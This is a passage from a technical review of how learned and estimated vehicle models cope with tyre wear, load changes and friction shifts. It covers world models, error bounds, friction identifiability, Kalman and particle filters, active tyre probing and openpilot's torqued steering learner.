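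Chen and Xia's replacement pairs old inputs with new ones so that the total distance within pairs is small, a technique called optimal transport, and then averages the difference in response within each pair. This measure is always well defined and can be estimated from samples. But it would have to pair an old record of four-degree slip with a motorway record of almost no slip, and those two responses differ even if the tyres have not worn. That makes it a poor gauge of wear, though it is acceptable for its intended purpose of bounding a model's error on new data. Chen and Xia tested it on enzyme data and images.

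Williams and colleagues draw a more practical distinction. The local operating distribution covers what the car has been doing lately, while the system identification distribution is a fixed collection of all the manoeuvres the car must be able to perform. Drift matters for safety if it changes the car's response anywhere in the system identification distribution, even if recent driving shows no evidence of it. By this standard, the tyres have been drifting since their first month on the motorway. If the car then swerves in the rain, the covariate shift exposes this concept drift.

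### A controller that changes its own data

The states a car visits depend on its controller, so p(x) changes whenever the controller does. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives a helicopter example. Engineers can fit a model accurately to data from near the desired flight path, but a controller built on that model may fly the helicopter elsewhere, where the model is poor. Other road users can add to the effect. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers an MPC that adopts a larger safety margin after engineers calibrate it on recorded encounters. Other agents react to its new behaviour, so the recorded encounters no longer represent those it will meet. The paper calls this endogenous distribution shift.

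An experiment in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) shows both kinds of shift in one car. The experimenters pulled socks over the rear wheels of a one-tenth-scale car to reduce their grip. The car's policy learned from a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards, and the policy and model both kept training as the car drove. Reward fell by around 20% as the car occasionally spun in corners. The policy then learned to drive slightly slower, and the training losses returned to their earlier levels.

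The socks caused concept drift, and the slower driving caused covariate shift away from the speeds at which the socks mattered. We therefore cannot tell from low losses whether the network learned the new grip or the car just stopped reaching its limit. Even before the car slowed down, the prediction error averaged over all state variables had barely changed, although the error in yaw rate had risen sharply. Driving slower on slippery wheels is sensible, but it produces little data that would show that grip had returned if somebody took the socks off. With gradual wear, a controller might slow down in such small steps that the car never spins, and spins were the clearest signal in this experiment.

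*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) analyses this feedback mathematically for networks trained offline and then placed in a control loop. In tests on a Duffing oscillator, a standard equation for a nonlinear spring, fixed networks drifted from the intended trajectory, while slow and bounded online learning limited the drift. The oscillator is much simpler than a car, whose tyres can saturate.

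### A trailer and an icy bend

Attaching a trailer suddenly increases the load and adds a body that swings. A hidden mass could represent the load, but the same speed, yaw rate and steering also produce different motions depending on the angle between car and trailer. That angle can change within a second, so a constant θ can't represent it. The model needs the angle and its rate of change as additional state variables.

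A single icy bend is an example of what Webb and colleagues call blip drift, an abrupt, brief change after which the old conditions return. They warn that a model that adapts to a blip loses accuracy afterwards unless it can restore its earlier version. However, in a test described in *MetaKoopman* (2026), a vehicle had to stop at a marker after the road changed from snow to polished ice, and models that did not adapt kept overshooting it. The controller therefore has to adapt within the bend and then drop the correction. If a map supplied μ for every stretch of road, the bend would be just an unusual input.

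Webb and colleagues also propose measures that apply to all these cases. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and end of a change, and duration is the time between them. Path length is the total distance the distribution moves during the change, and average rate is path length divided by duration. For a tyre that warms up on every commute and cools every night, the change over a year has a long path length but almost no magnitude. Tread wear goes in one direction, so its path length and magnitude are about equal.

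When experimenters swap new tyres for worn ones, they can reproduce the magnitude of two years' wear but not its duration, because the swap takes an hour. Such a test can show whether a controller copes with worn tyres, but not whether it would have followed a change whose daily steps were smaller than the sensor noise. Even Webb and colleagues used only abrupt changes in their pilot study, which switched each stream of synthetic data from one distribution to another in a single step.

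### How small errors grow

A planner applies its dynamics model repeatedly, so each prediction starts from the previous prediction's error. Suppose that one step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any existing error by at most L. The errors e after successive steps then satisfy

e₁ ≤ ε

e₂ ≤ Lε + ε

e₃ ≤ L²ε + Lε + ε

and after N steps the geometric series adds up to

e_N ≤ ε (L^N − 1) / (L − 1)

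If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply Nε. With ε = 0.01 m/s, the bound is:

| Growth per step, L | After 40 steps | After 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.17 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 1.00 | 0.40 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 1.05 | 1.2 m/s | 9.7 m/s |

At 50 milliseconds a step, these predictions reach two and four seconds ahead. While the tyres grip well, they damp sideways disturbances, so errors in sideways speed tend to shrink. Once the rear tyres are past their peak grip, a small error in yaw rate can grow into a spin. A loss of grip can therefore raise both ε and L. A bound of 9.7 m/s is too loose to be useful, but it shows why long predictions of a sliding car are unreliable.

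Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this bound for both random and deterministic motion. L can be the growth constant of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller, and the bound is tight for deterministic linear models. Their ε has to hold for every state and command. An average error from motorway recordings is not enough, because the recordings leave out the slip angles at which worn tyres differ most from new ones.

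Planning can make matters worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent that plans inside a flawed model may exploit the flaws. Picking the command sequence with the best predicted result favours sequences whose results the model overestimates. If the model's μ is too high, these include fast cornering.

Replanning from a fresh measurement removes the accumulated error but does not change ε. Tyre wear can raise ε over months, and the bound rises in proportion. If ε doubles to 0.02 m/s, the two-second bound for L = 1.05 rises from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s.

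*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a policy imitates an expert driver, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even if disturbances die out quickly both in the system itself and under the expert's control. The proof uses specially constructed systems, so it doesn't show how often this happens in cars.

### An old policy on a changed car

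Most work on changed vehicle dynamics concerns the controller that follows a path. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, study the policy that chooses where to go. They divide the state into the car's own state, sⁱ, and the state of its surroundings, sᵉ, and assume that commands affect the surroundings only through the car's motion:

p(next s | s, a) = p(next sᵉ | sᵉ, sⁱ) p(next sⁱ | sⁱ, a)

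Other drivers react to where the car goes, regardless of its pedal position. A change in the car's mass therefore alters only how the car responds to its pedals, and everything the controller has learned about traffic remains valid.

They then ask what return, meaning the total discounted reward R, an old policy π will earn on a changed car. If p describes the original car, p_M the changed one and τ a complete drive, the answer is

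J_M(π) = average over drives in the original car of [p_M(τ) / p(τ)] R(τ)

with π choosing the commands in both cars. The ratio gives more weight to drives that have become more likely. The policy and the surroundings contribute equally to its top and bottom and cancel, which leaves one factor per step for the car's own motion. If each of 100 steps is 5% less likely in the changed car, the drive's weight falls to 0.006. Old drives thus quickly lose their value as evidence about the changed car, and the ratio is undefined for drives that the original car could never have made. The formula is better for explaining why performance drops than for predicting by how much.

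Vehicle Dynamics embedded Dreamer (VDD) builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy on drives simulated by a world model. In VDD, the network that predicts the surroundings receives the car's acceleration and yaw rate instead of its steering and throttle commands. A separate physical model predicts the car's motion. The policy outputs a target state, and a conventional feedback controller turns it into steering and throttle commands.

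Two additions deal with a changed car. Policy adjustment during deployment calculates the state the original command would have produced in the original car, then uses a model of the new car to find the command that produces the same state. For example, a car with 25% more mass would get 25% more driving force. This fails if the new car cannot reach that state. Policy augmentation during training simulates drives in cars with other parameters and gives the policy the ratio of each parameter to its original value. Both require the new car's parameters.

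Results with the unmodified car were mixed. On a simulated roundabout, VDD reached its destination in 70% of episodes and DreamerV3 in 53%. At an intersection, VDD succeeded in 88% and DreamerV3 in 91%. On recorded traffic from Pittsburgh, VDD succeeded in 77% and DreamerV3 in 79%, while a simple rule-based driver given exact positions succeeded in 93%.

The main test scaled the car's mass, originally 1,100 kg, and its maximum steering angle, originally 40 degrees, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Each of the 25 combinations ran for 100 episodes. DreamerV3's performance fell in most of them. In a case study with both factors at 0.75, DreamerV3 left the road while VDD arrived safely. VDD's performance stayed stable across the range of masses but fell when the maximum steering angle was reduced. Training on imagined cars recovered much of that loss at the smallest angle. Adjusting DreamerV3's commands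 helped more with changes in mass than with changes in maximum steering angle, which supports the argument that some changes require a new plan as well as new commands.

These results provide little evidence about grip, because VDD's physical model has no tyre slip and Li, Pan and colleagues restrict it to sideways accelerations below half of μg, about 4.4 m/s² at μ = 0.9. Each test car also kept the same parameters throughout. In a further experiment, VDD started with wrong parameters and improved its estimates after every ten episodes, and its reward tended to rise. Only the estimates changed in that experiment, whereas tyre wear gradually changes the car itself.

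World models that generate video have more trouble with friction than with following a path. In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of them on simulated drives with five vehicles, four friction coefficients and four speeds. Ten of the models came within 20% of the reference score for following the right path. On a score for obeying the friction limit and responding correctly to changed conditions, the best model, DrivingWorld, reached 91.6% of the reference, while nine others reached 78% or less. Epona best reproduced the trend as conditions changed, but it stayed within the friction limit in only 39% of frames, compared with 90% for the reference video.

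DrivingWorld and the other models made for driving also received the trajectory or vehicle poses as input, which probably made the task easier. The simulator made low friction visible too, by showing a different or wet road surface. Worn tread doesn't change how the road looks on camera, so a policy trained on these videos would have to learn about it from the car's motion.

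## What ordinary driving reveals about grip

A car's motion can reveal worn tread only if the wear changes that motion, and in gentle driving it barely does. A parameter is identifiable from a set of data if no other value would explain the data equally well. When two hidden conditions produce the same motion, no learning method can tell them apart, however long the recording. Identifiability therefore depends on the driving as well as the car. Excitation is variation in the driving strong enough to reveal a parameter, and some parameters need far more of it than others.

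### Two tyres with the same initial slope

Two example tyres follow the simplified Magic Formula, with force divided by vertical load. Both have C = 1.5 and an initial slope, BCD, of 15 per radian, but the peak D is 1.0 for the first and 0.7 for the second. B must therefore be 10 for the first tyre and 14.3 for the second.

| Slip angle | Force with a peak of 1.0 | Force with a peak of 0.7 | Shortfall |
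|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 rad (0.6°) | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.7% |
| 0.03 rad (1.7°) | 0.423 | 0.399 | 6% |
| 0.05 rad (2.9°) | 0.641 | 0.561 | 12% |
| 0.1 rad (5.7°) | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |

At 0.01 rad the car is cornering gently, at about 0.15 g, and the tyres are practically identical. In a swerve that needs 0.8 g, one tyre holds and the other slides. An approximation for small angles shows why the difference opens up so late:

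F ≈ 15 α − 10.6 B² α³

The first term is the same for both tyres, and only the second depends on the peak. The second term is proportional to the cube of the slip angle, so halving the angle divides the difference in force between the tyres by eight.

The difference at 0.01 rad is 0.01 m/s² of sideways acceleration. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) gives simulated accelerometers a noise of 0.2 m/s², about 20 times as much. Averaging a couple of thousand readings would bring the random noise below the difference, but it would not remove a constant sensor error. It also would not tell the two tyres apart if the initial slope is unknown, because a tyre with a peak of 1.0 and a slope 0.7% lower would produce the same force as the worse tyre.

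### How hard the tyres have to work

Albinsson (2015), in *Online State Estimation in Electrified Vehicles Linked to Vehicle Dynamics*, calculated how much force a tyre must produce before its data reveal μ. The calculation uses the brush model, which treats the tread as a row of bristles that bend and then slide. For braking or driving, the force is

F = C_σ σ − C_σ² σ² / (3 μ F_z) + C_σ³ σ³ / (27 μ² F_z²)

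The slip ratio, σ, is the lengthwise counterpart of the slip angle. It is the difference between the tread's speed and the car's speed, as a fraction of the car's speed. C_σ is the slip stiffness, the initial slope of this curve. As in the cornering example, the linear term does not contain μ.

Albinsson then applied the Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem that gives the smallest variance any unbiased estimator can achieve. For an axle that carries 7,400 N, with μ = 1 and force noise of about 92 N, the smallest possible standard deviations of the estimated μ are:

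| Number of samples | Force up to 0.3 of load | Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.047 |
| 110 | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| 460 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.008 |

Ten samples from hard braking are worth more than 460 from gentle braking. Matching those ten would take about 3,200 of the gentler samples.

On real tyres, the error is larger than the bound predicts. Albinsson fitted the brush model to 360 samples from a car, with forces up to 0.8 of the load, and got μ = 1.0. An emergency stop with anti-lock brakes had given about 1.15, so the error was about 0.15, compared with around 0.03 from the bound. The tyre did not follow the brush model exactly, and the wheel-speed signals contained disturbances that the calculation left out. More data of the same kind would reduce the effect of random noise but not the error caused by the model's shape.

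Ordinary driving reveals ice much more easily than a fall in dry grip from 1.0 to 0.9. Braking at 2 m/s² takes a tyre with μ = 0.3 to two thirds of its limit, but a tyre with μ = 1 to only a fifth. When μ = 0.3, 110 samples in which the tyre force reaches only 0.2 of the load are enough to estimate μ with a standard deviation of 0.03.

*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) avoids tyre-model errors by estimating μ without a tyre model. It takes μ to be the highest ratio of horizontal force to load that the car has reached without slipping. A racing car is often near its limit, so this estimate may be close to the true value. For a commuter who never exceeds 0.3 g, it shows only that μ is at least 0.3. The estimate also cannot fall, because it is a maximum over all past driving, so it has to be reset when the tyres wear or the road gets wet.

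### Inferring the peak from the slope

Gentle driving does reveal the initial slope, and some researchers have tried to infer the peak from it. Their argument is as follows:

1. A car can measure its tyres' stiffness in ordinary driving.
2. Tyres are less stiff on slippery surfaces than on grippy ones.
3. Nothing else changes the stiffness much, or the car can correct for whatever does.
4. A measured stiffness therefore indicates the peak grip.

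The measurement is noisy but possible, as the filter tests below show. The link between stiffness and slipperiness holds for snow, which lowers both the slope and the peak, but it is weak on hard roads. Carlson (2004), in *Estimation with Applications for Automobile Dead Reckoning and Control*, measured the lengthwise stiffness of two tyres under several conditions. Pressure, tread depth, load and temperature all affected stiffness strongly, while going from dry to wet asphalt affected it least. A change in stiffness on asphalt is therefore more likely to come from the tyre's pressure or temperature than from rain.

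Andrieux, Vandanjon and colleagues (2010), in *New results on the relation between tyre-road longitudinal stiffness*, tested the inference directly by driving a car with different tyres over a range of pavement textures. Stiffness did not distinguish between pavements whose peak friction differed almost threefold, and worn tyres were stiffer than new ones. Ojala cites this result as a reason not to trust the method.

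Sensors can measure tyre pressure and temperature, and mileage gives a rough idea of tread depth, but each tyre model would need its own calibration, and owners can fit any legal tyre. Albinsson found no general relation between slip stiffness and friction in the literature, and recommends estimating the two separately, which again requires hard driving. A large fall in stiffness can still warn of snow.

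Steering torque gives an earlier warning of the grip limit than sideways force does. The sideways force on a cornering tyre acts slightly behind the centre of the contact patch, by a distance called the pneumatic trail. The rear of the patch slides first, which moves the force forward, so the trail shrinks before the total force peaks. Hsu (2009) used this effect to detect the limit before an experimental car reached it, on dry pavement and on gravel. The car still has to corner for this to work, but less hard than if the estimate relied on sideways force alone. It can also be hard to tell what caused a change in torque. In the motorcycle tests described earlier, low pressure raised the steering torque as much as wear did.

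### Filters for stiffness and mass

Stiffness is worth estimating even if it does not give the peak, because it governs how the car responds in ordinary bends. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate together with its variance and revises both after every measurement. Let s be the cornering stiffness divided by load, P the variance of its estimate, F the measured force divided by load, and R the variance of the measurement noise. If the slip angle α is known, each cycle consists of four calculations:

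P ← P + Q

K = P α / (α² P + R)

s ← s + K (F − s α)

P ← (1 − K α) P

The first line adds a little uncertainty, Q, because the stiffness may have changed since the last cycle. Q determines how fast the filter reacts, and choosing it is a problem in itself. The gain, K, then sets how far the estimate moves when the measured force differs from the predicted one.

Suppose the estimate is 15 per radian with a standard deviation of 3, and the force noise is 0.02. Ignoring Q, one measurement at a slip angle of 0.01 rad lowers the standard deviation to 1.7. At 0.001 rad, it falls only to 2.97. On a straight road α is zero, so K is zero and measurements don't change the estimate, while Q makes it steadily less certain.

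Production cars do not measure sideways speed, however, so the slip angle is uncertain and the filter has to estimate it along with the stiffness. An extended Kalman filter approximates the resulting nonlinear equations with straight lines around the current estimate. A particle filter instead uses many alternative estimates.

Berntorp and Di Cairano (2018) describe a particle filter of this kind in *Tire-Stiffness and Vehicle-State Estimation Based on Noise-Adaptive Particle Filtering*. It uses only a car's wheel-speed sensors, accelerometers, gyroscope and steering-angle measurements. Each of its 500 particles is a guess at the car's speeds and yaw rate, with its own probability distribution for the front and rear tyre stiffness. In every cycle, the filter compares the particles' predictions with the sensor readings and gives more weight to particles whose predictions are more accurate.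 It then updates each particle's stiffness distribution and draws a random value from it to predict the next state. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the filter copies them and discards the rest. It also estimates slowly varying sensor errors.

The test of the filter used a mid-size SUV, with stiffness values from a test bench as the ground truth. On snow, each drive lasted about 40 seconds, with a straight followed by weaving. The filter started with stiffness values about 50% too high and stayed off on the straight because there was too little excitation. Its estimates reached the right values within a few seconds of the first turn, with a steady error below 4% at the front and 1% at the rear. An extended Kalman filter was unreliable on the same data, even after two working days of tuning.

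The test on dry asphalt was closer to everyday use, with 400 seconds of normal driving on a two-lane road that needed little steering. The filter stayed off for the first 67 seconds. After that, its average error was below 1%, but individual estimates scattered with a standard deviation of 6.5%. In the run shown in detail, the largest error was 9%, and it occurred when there was little excitation.

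The true stiffness was constant in all of these drives, so the tests show how well the filter finds a fixed value. If stiffness rose by 20% over 40,000 km, it would change by 0.25% in a 500 km day. Tracking this change would require averaging over many days, and any error that varied with temperature or load would have to be smaller than the change. The filter also assumes that force is proportional to slip angle, so even a perfect result would give the slope of the force curve but not its peak.

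Load adds another ambiguity. An accelerometer measures force divided by mass, so with linear tyres its readings give only the ratio of stiffness to mass. If four passengers and luggage raise a car's mass from 1,500 to 1,875 kg and the filter still uses 1,500, it will underestimate the stiffness by 20%. Estimating the mass at the same time does not entirely solve this, because multiplying the mass, the yaw inertia and every tyre stiffness by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged. Motion sensors alone therefore cannot determine their absolute values.

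The filter in *Joint Tire-Stiffness and Vehicle-Inertial Parameter Estimation for Improved Predictive Control* (Berntorp, Quirynen and Vaskov, 2021) therefore assumes that mass and inertia stay nearly constant during a drive and tend to rise together, while stiffness may change at any time. In simulated weaving at 40 km/h, it found the correct mass but the wrong inertia. A measurement of force in newtons would remove the ambiguity between these parameters. Albinsson obtained one from wheel torque, which is easy to estimate with electric motors, and found the mass to within 3% in road tests. The centre of gravity and yaw inertia remained difficult to estimate, because separating them from cornering stiffness takes quick steering movements that are rare in normal driving. The number of fastened seat belts turned out to be a better guide.

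Berntorp and colleagues also connected their filter to an MPC and simulated nine double lane changes at 19 m/s, with the middle three on snow. Across 100 runs, estimating mass and inertia as well as stiffness lowered the average tracking cost from 3.14 to 2.09, compared with 0.70 for a controller given the true model. A controller with fixed asphalt values lost control on snow every time. The adaptive controllers overshot the first lane change on snow because their estimates could not adjust to the snow until the car had begun to turn. A controller with fixed snow values had a higher cost, 3.34, but never crossed the road boundaries because it was already cautious when the car reached the snow.

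### Probing the tyres on purpose

If normal driving does not excite the tyres enough, the car can excite them deliberately. Albinsson distinguishes probing while the driver is already braking or accelerating from probing at a time set by the car. In the first case, the car might brake with two wheels instead of four, so that each of the two provides twice the braking force. The driver is less likely to notice because they already expect the speed to change. But this kind of braking test has to wait until the driver brakes, and an emergency system may need a value of μ sooner.

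The second kind works even at constant speed, by driving one axle and braking the other. If the driver asks for an acceleration a, the axle forces must satisfy

F_front + F_rear = m a

At constant speed the acceleration a is zero, and the driving and braking forces can both be large as long as they cancel. In Albinsson's road tests, the engine gradually increased the torque on the front wheels while the rear brakes kept the speed constant. This method could identify μ when the forces were large enough, but tended to underestimate it otherwise.

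*Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a method for electric cars with separately controlled wheel motors, called torque vectoring for active learning. In simulation, a particle filter given only the driver's inputs tracked the friction in use well but never narrowed its range of estimates for peak friction. The controller therefore predicts the force that each of several small changes in rear torque would produce, and chooses the change that should bring the rear tyres closest to their estimated peak, taking the uncertainty of the estimate into account. The front wheels supply whatever force is needed to give the driver the requested acceleration.

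In one simulation, a Jaguar XE drove for 400 seconds on a road that changed nine times between dry, wet and snowy. In a typical probe, the controller identified the tyre curve in about 0.5 seconds, and the whole probe took 2.5 seconds, including the gradual transitions from and to normal driving. On snow, it estimated the curve's peak at 0.284, when the true value was 0.3. The car drove only in a straight line, and the surface changed abruptly each time.

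Probing uses a lot of power for a short time. Holding an axle at a peak force of 7,400 N at 25 m/s takes 185 kW, while the other axle brakes with the same power. Sullivan and colleagues calculate that continuous probing would use 247 kW on average, against 6.8 kW for normal driving. Their controller probes only when the estimate is uncertain, which lowers the average to 10.4 kW. With energy recovery it needs 1.9 kW, about 75% more than the 1.1 kW for normal driving with recovery. This comparison is fairer than the one they make with normal driving without recovery, which uses more power than their controller does with it. A car that met fewer changes of surface would probe less often.

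The tyres also wear faster during a probe, although the greatest wear typically lasts under 0.6 seconds per change of surface. Comfort depends on how well the opposing forces cancel. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the earlier method from Albinsson's tests left an acceleration error of 0.7 m/s², which passengers would probably feel.

The greatest cost is the risk of losing control. A tyre at its peak in the lengthwise direction has almost no sideways force left, so rear tyres in this state cannot stop a spin. Even a milder probe reduces their cornering stiffness. The standard measure of this danger is the understeer gradient:

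K_us = F_zf / C_f − F_zr / C_r

Here F_zf and F_zr are the loads on the front and rear axles, and C_f and C_r their cornering stiffnesses. If K_us is negative, the car becomes unstable above the speed

v_crit = sqrt(g l / |K_us|)

where l is the wheelbase. A car with a stiffness of 15 per radian per unit of load on both axles has K_us = 0. If a probe lowers the rear value to 10, K_us becomes −0.033, and with a 2.7 m wheelbase the critical speed is 28 m/s, about 101 km/h. The controller checks this speed and does not probe above it. It also needs spare grip. When the simulated road changed from snow to wet at 320 seconds, the driver's demand for acceleration prevented a full probe, and the estimate remained poor for about 25 seconds.

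An unexpected patch of ice is worse, because a force that was safe on asphalt can make the wheels slip almost at once. Albinsson considers sudden changes in friction one of the largest difficulties for probing, and stresses that the car must be able to stop probing quickly.

For slow wear, the timing of probes matters more than their number. Sullivan and colleagues' filter becomes overconfident when the road stays the same for a long time, so they use the windscreen's rain sensor to reset the filter's estimate of the tyre curve. Gradual wear during a dry summer would not trigger the sensor, but the first rain would, and a probe could then measure wet grip just when the worn tread begins to matter. Sullivan and colleagues did not simulate worn tyres, though.

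### Measurements from other cars

A car can also benefit from other cars' hard braking and cornering. Ojala proposes FrictionMap, which turns recorded drives into a map of μ along the road. A Kalman filter processes each recording forwards, then a backward pass uses later measurements to correct earlier estimates. The method keeps only the moments when combined slip exceeds 0.15, which for a tyre that is only cornering means a slip angle of 8.5 degrees, and divides each axle's horizontal force by its vertical load. It takes the five highest ratios from every 20 m of road, and a Gaussian process fills in the stretches between them.

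In a simulated drive with hard acceleration, braking and steering, FrictionMap's average error in μ was 0.05. The best filter that estimated μ during the drive had an error of 0.10, and it ignored measurements when the slip was too small to distinguish from noise. Filters that didn't do this had errors of 0.26 to 0.29, because they kept adjusting their estimates using data that contained almost no information about μ. Ojala expects FrictionMap to do worse in natural driving, where few tyres reach such high slip.

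A shared map also mixes the effects of the road with those of the tyres on the cars that measured it. In the ADAC tests described earlier, the best new tyres braked 60% harder in the wet than the worst, so a value measured by a car with good tyres could be far too high for a car with poor ones. Comparing a car's measurements with the map over many roads might show how its tyres differ from the average and how that difference grows with wear. Ojala simulated only one car on one set of tyres, so the study did not test this.

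## How quickly an estimate should follow a changing vehicle

Even when a car corners hard enough to reveal something about its tyres, each reading is noisy. Averaging many readings reduces the noise, but the older ones describe the vehicle as it used to be. The average should therefore cover a shorter period when the vehicle is changing faster.

### The best averaging window

Suppose a car takes regular readings of a parameter, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, while the parameter drifts by ρ from one reading to the next. The average of the last N readings has a noise variance of σ²/N. Those readings are about N/2 intervals old on average, so the result also lags behind the true value by about ρN/2. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives the expected squared error:

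σ²/N + ρ²N²/4

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The derivative with respect to N is −σ²/N² + ρ²N/2, which is zero when

N = (2σ²/ρ²)^(1/3)

Suppose a car measures the friction coefficient μ ten times a second with a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.1, which is optimistic for ordinary driving. On a drying road, μ might rise by 0.006 a minute. Tyre wear might change it by 0.1 over 1,000 hours, about a tyre's life at an average of 40 km/h.

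| | Drying road | Tyre wear |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per reading, ρ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Best window | 58 s | 3.8 hours |
| Typical error with that window | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Time to come within 0.05 after a sudden drop of 0.3 | 49 s | 3.2 hours |

The wear is 3,600 times slower than the drying, but its window is only 235 times longer, because the ideal window length N is proportional to the drift rate ρ to the power of −2/3. An engineer doesn't need to know the drift rate precisely, because a window half the ideal length raises the typical error by 19%, and one twice the ideal length raises it by 29%.

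The last row of the table shows how averaging delays the estimate. Suppose μ drops from 0.9 to 0.6 when rain starts. A moving average approaches the new value linearly as new readings replace old ones. Ten seconds after the drop, the 58-second window gives 0.85, which would allow 20.4 m/s in the 50 m bend when the real limit is 17.2 m/s. The 3.8-hour window still gives 0.9. At 21 m/s, the car travels 1 km before the shorter window comes within 0.05 of the true value, and 240 km before the longer one does.

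The 3.8-hour figure also assumes that the errors in the readings are independent. Tyre temperature, load or a sensor offset can push all the readings of one drive in the same direction. If each half-hour drive has a shared error of 0.02, the best window for wear is about 68 drives, or 34 hours of driving. The typical error is then 0.003, nine times as large as in the table, and taking more readings per second would hardly reduce it. A car therefore has to carry its estimates over from one drive to the next for weeks to follow tyre wear.

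### Forgetting old readings gradually

A car can average over hours without storing 137,000 readings. It only has to keep the latest estimate and correct it a little each time:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × reading

Each new reading multiplies the weight of all earlier readings by the forgetting factor λ, which is slightly less than 1. This estimate has the same noise and lag as a plain average over (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) readings. The 58-second window corresponds to λ = 0.9966, and the 3.8-hour window to λ = 0.9999854.

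After a sudden drop, the error now decays exponentially, with a time constant of about half the window. With λ = 0.9966, the estimate falls to 0.81 after ten seconds, closer to the true value than the moving average's 0.85. But old readings never lose all their weight, so the estimate takes 52 s to come within 0.05 of the true value, slightly longer than the moving average.

A Kalman filter does the same thing if it measures the parameter directly and the noise is constant. Its gain, K, settles at a value that satisfies

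K² / (1 − K) = Q / R

and the filter then behaves like an exponential average with λ = 1 − K. Choosing Q, the uncertainty added in each cycle, is therefore the same as choosing a window.

Q is easy to set badly for wear because it describes a random walk, in which the parameter may go up or down at every step. A random walk that typically moves by 0.1 in 1,000 hours calls for a time constant of ten minutes, while steady wear of the same total size calls for 1.9 hours. Older readings are less useful for a random walk because it could have changed direction within the past hour, whereas tread only gets thinner. An engineer who sets Q from the total change alone will therefore get a noisier estimate than necessary.

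Forgetting becomes dangerous when the driving provides no information, as on a straight road. A least-squares estimator with a forgetting factor still divides its variance by λ at every reading. With λ = 0.9966 and ten readings a second, ten minutes of straight road multiply the variance by about 800 million. The estimator then gives almost no weight to its earlier estimate, so noise in the first bend can throw the new one far off. A Kalman filter tuned to the same window adds a fixed Q to the variance at each reading instead of dividing by λ, so its standard deviation grows only from 0.006 to about 0.027 in those ten minutes.

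No single window length suits both gradual wear and sudden rain. A car can run a fast and a slow estimate side by side, or keep a long window of data and discard that data when a separate test detects a change.

### A steering learner in ordinary cars

Learners of this kind already run on public roads. The American company comma.ai sells a device that adds lane centring and adaptive cruise control to existing cars, using its open-source software, openpilot. More than 30,000 drivers use it, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* (2026). A neural network watches the road and plans where the car should go. In many models, a separate controller then works out how much torque to apply to the steering, using a straight-line relation:

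sideways acceleration = factor × steering command + offset

The command is a fraction of the maximum steering torque that the software can request. If the factor is 2.5 m/s², a bend that needs 0.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration requires a command of 0.32. If the factor then falls by 10%, the same command produces only 0.72 m/s². Feedback corrects the shortfall, but only after the car has started to run wide.

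At first, comma used one factor for every car of the same model. In *openpilot 0.9.0*, its release announcement of November 2022, the company writes that the right value also depends on tyre wear, tyre pressure, road quality and the steering column. It therefore added torqued, a background program that learns the relation for each individual car. A version of the code from before 2025's delay learner works in seven steps:

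1. Pair each measured sideways acceleration with the steering command sent a fixed delay earlier. The acceleration is speed times yaw rate, minus the effect of a banked road.
2. Keep the pair only if openpilot has steered for the past two seconds without help from the driver, the speed is above 15 m/s, the command is more than 2% of the maximum and the sideways acceleration is at most 1 m/s².
3. Sort the pairs into eight bins by steering command, from −0.5 to 0.5, with up to 1,500 pairs in each. Wait for 4,000 pairs in total, including at least 100 in each outer bin and 500 in each of the four middle ones.
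4. Four times a second, fit a line to 2,000 of the pairs. Its slope is the factor, and the scatter around it gives a value for friction.
5. Clip the factor to within 30% of the default for that car model, and the friction value to within 50%.
6. Smooth the results with an exponential average.
7. Save the smoothed values and the pairs for the next drive.

The bins stop nearly straight driving from dominating the fit. They also mean that torqued drops old data as new data arrives, rather than after a set time. At 20 pairs a second, a bin fills in 75 seconds of suitable driving, and each new pair then replaces the oldest. If a car uses the strongest left-hand commands 1% of the time, the bin for those commands covers about the last two hours of driving. A long straight adds few pairs and so displaces few old ones, which avoids the runaway variance described above. However, the fit mixes data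 of different ages. After a change of tyres, the middle bins could soon contain only data from the new set while the outer bins still contain data from the old one.

The fit in step 4 uses total least squares, which minimises the perpendicular distances from the points to the line. The command acting on the car at a given instant is uncertain, partly because of the delay. Ordinary least squares assumes that only the acceleration contains errors, so errors in the command, the horizontal variable, make its line too flat. If the commands vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, ordinary least squares underestimates the factor by about 6%.

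The scatter value, which the code calls a friction coefficient, is meant to describe friction in the steering mechanism, not μ, so ice under the tyres need not lower it. Steering friction makes the car respond differently when the torque is rising than when it is falling, which spreads the points into a band. The program takes 1.5 standard deviations of the scatter as the size of this effect. Bumps and gusts also widen the band, so a rough road could raise the value even if the steering hasn't changed.

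Torqued also cannot learn how much grip is left. It learns only from lateral accelerations up to 1 m/s², about a tenth of g, where tyres with very different peak grip behave almost alike. Combined with the minimum speed of 15 m/s, this limit excludes every flat bend with a radius under 225 m, including the 50 m bend in the earlier examples. The straight-line relation also assumes a constant pneumatic trail, which is reasonable for such gentle bends but leaves out the shrinking trail that Hsu used as an early warning of the grip limit.

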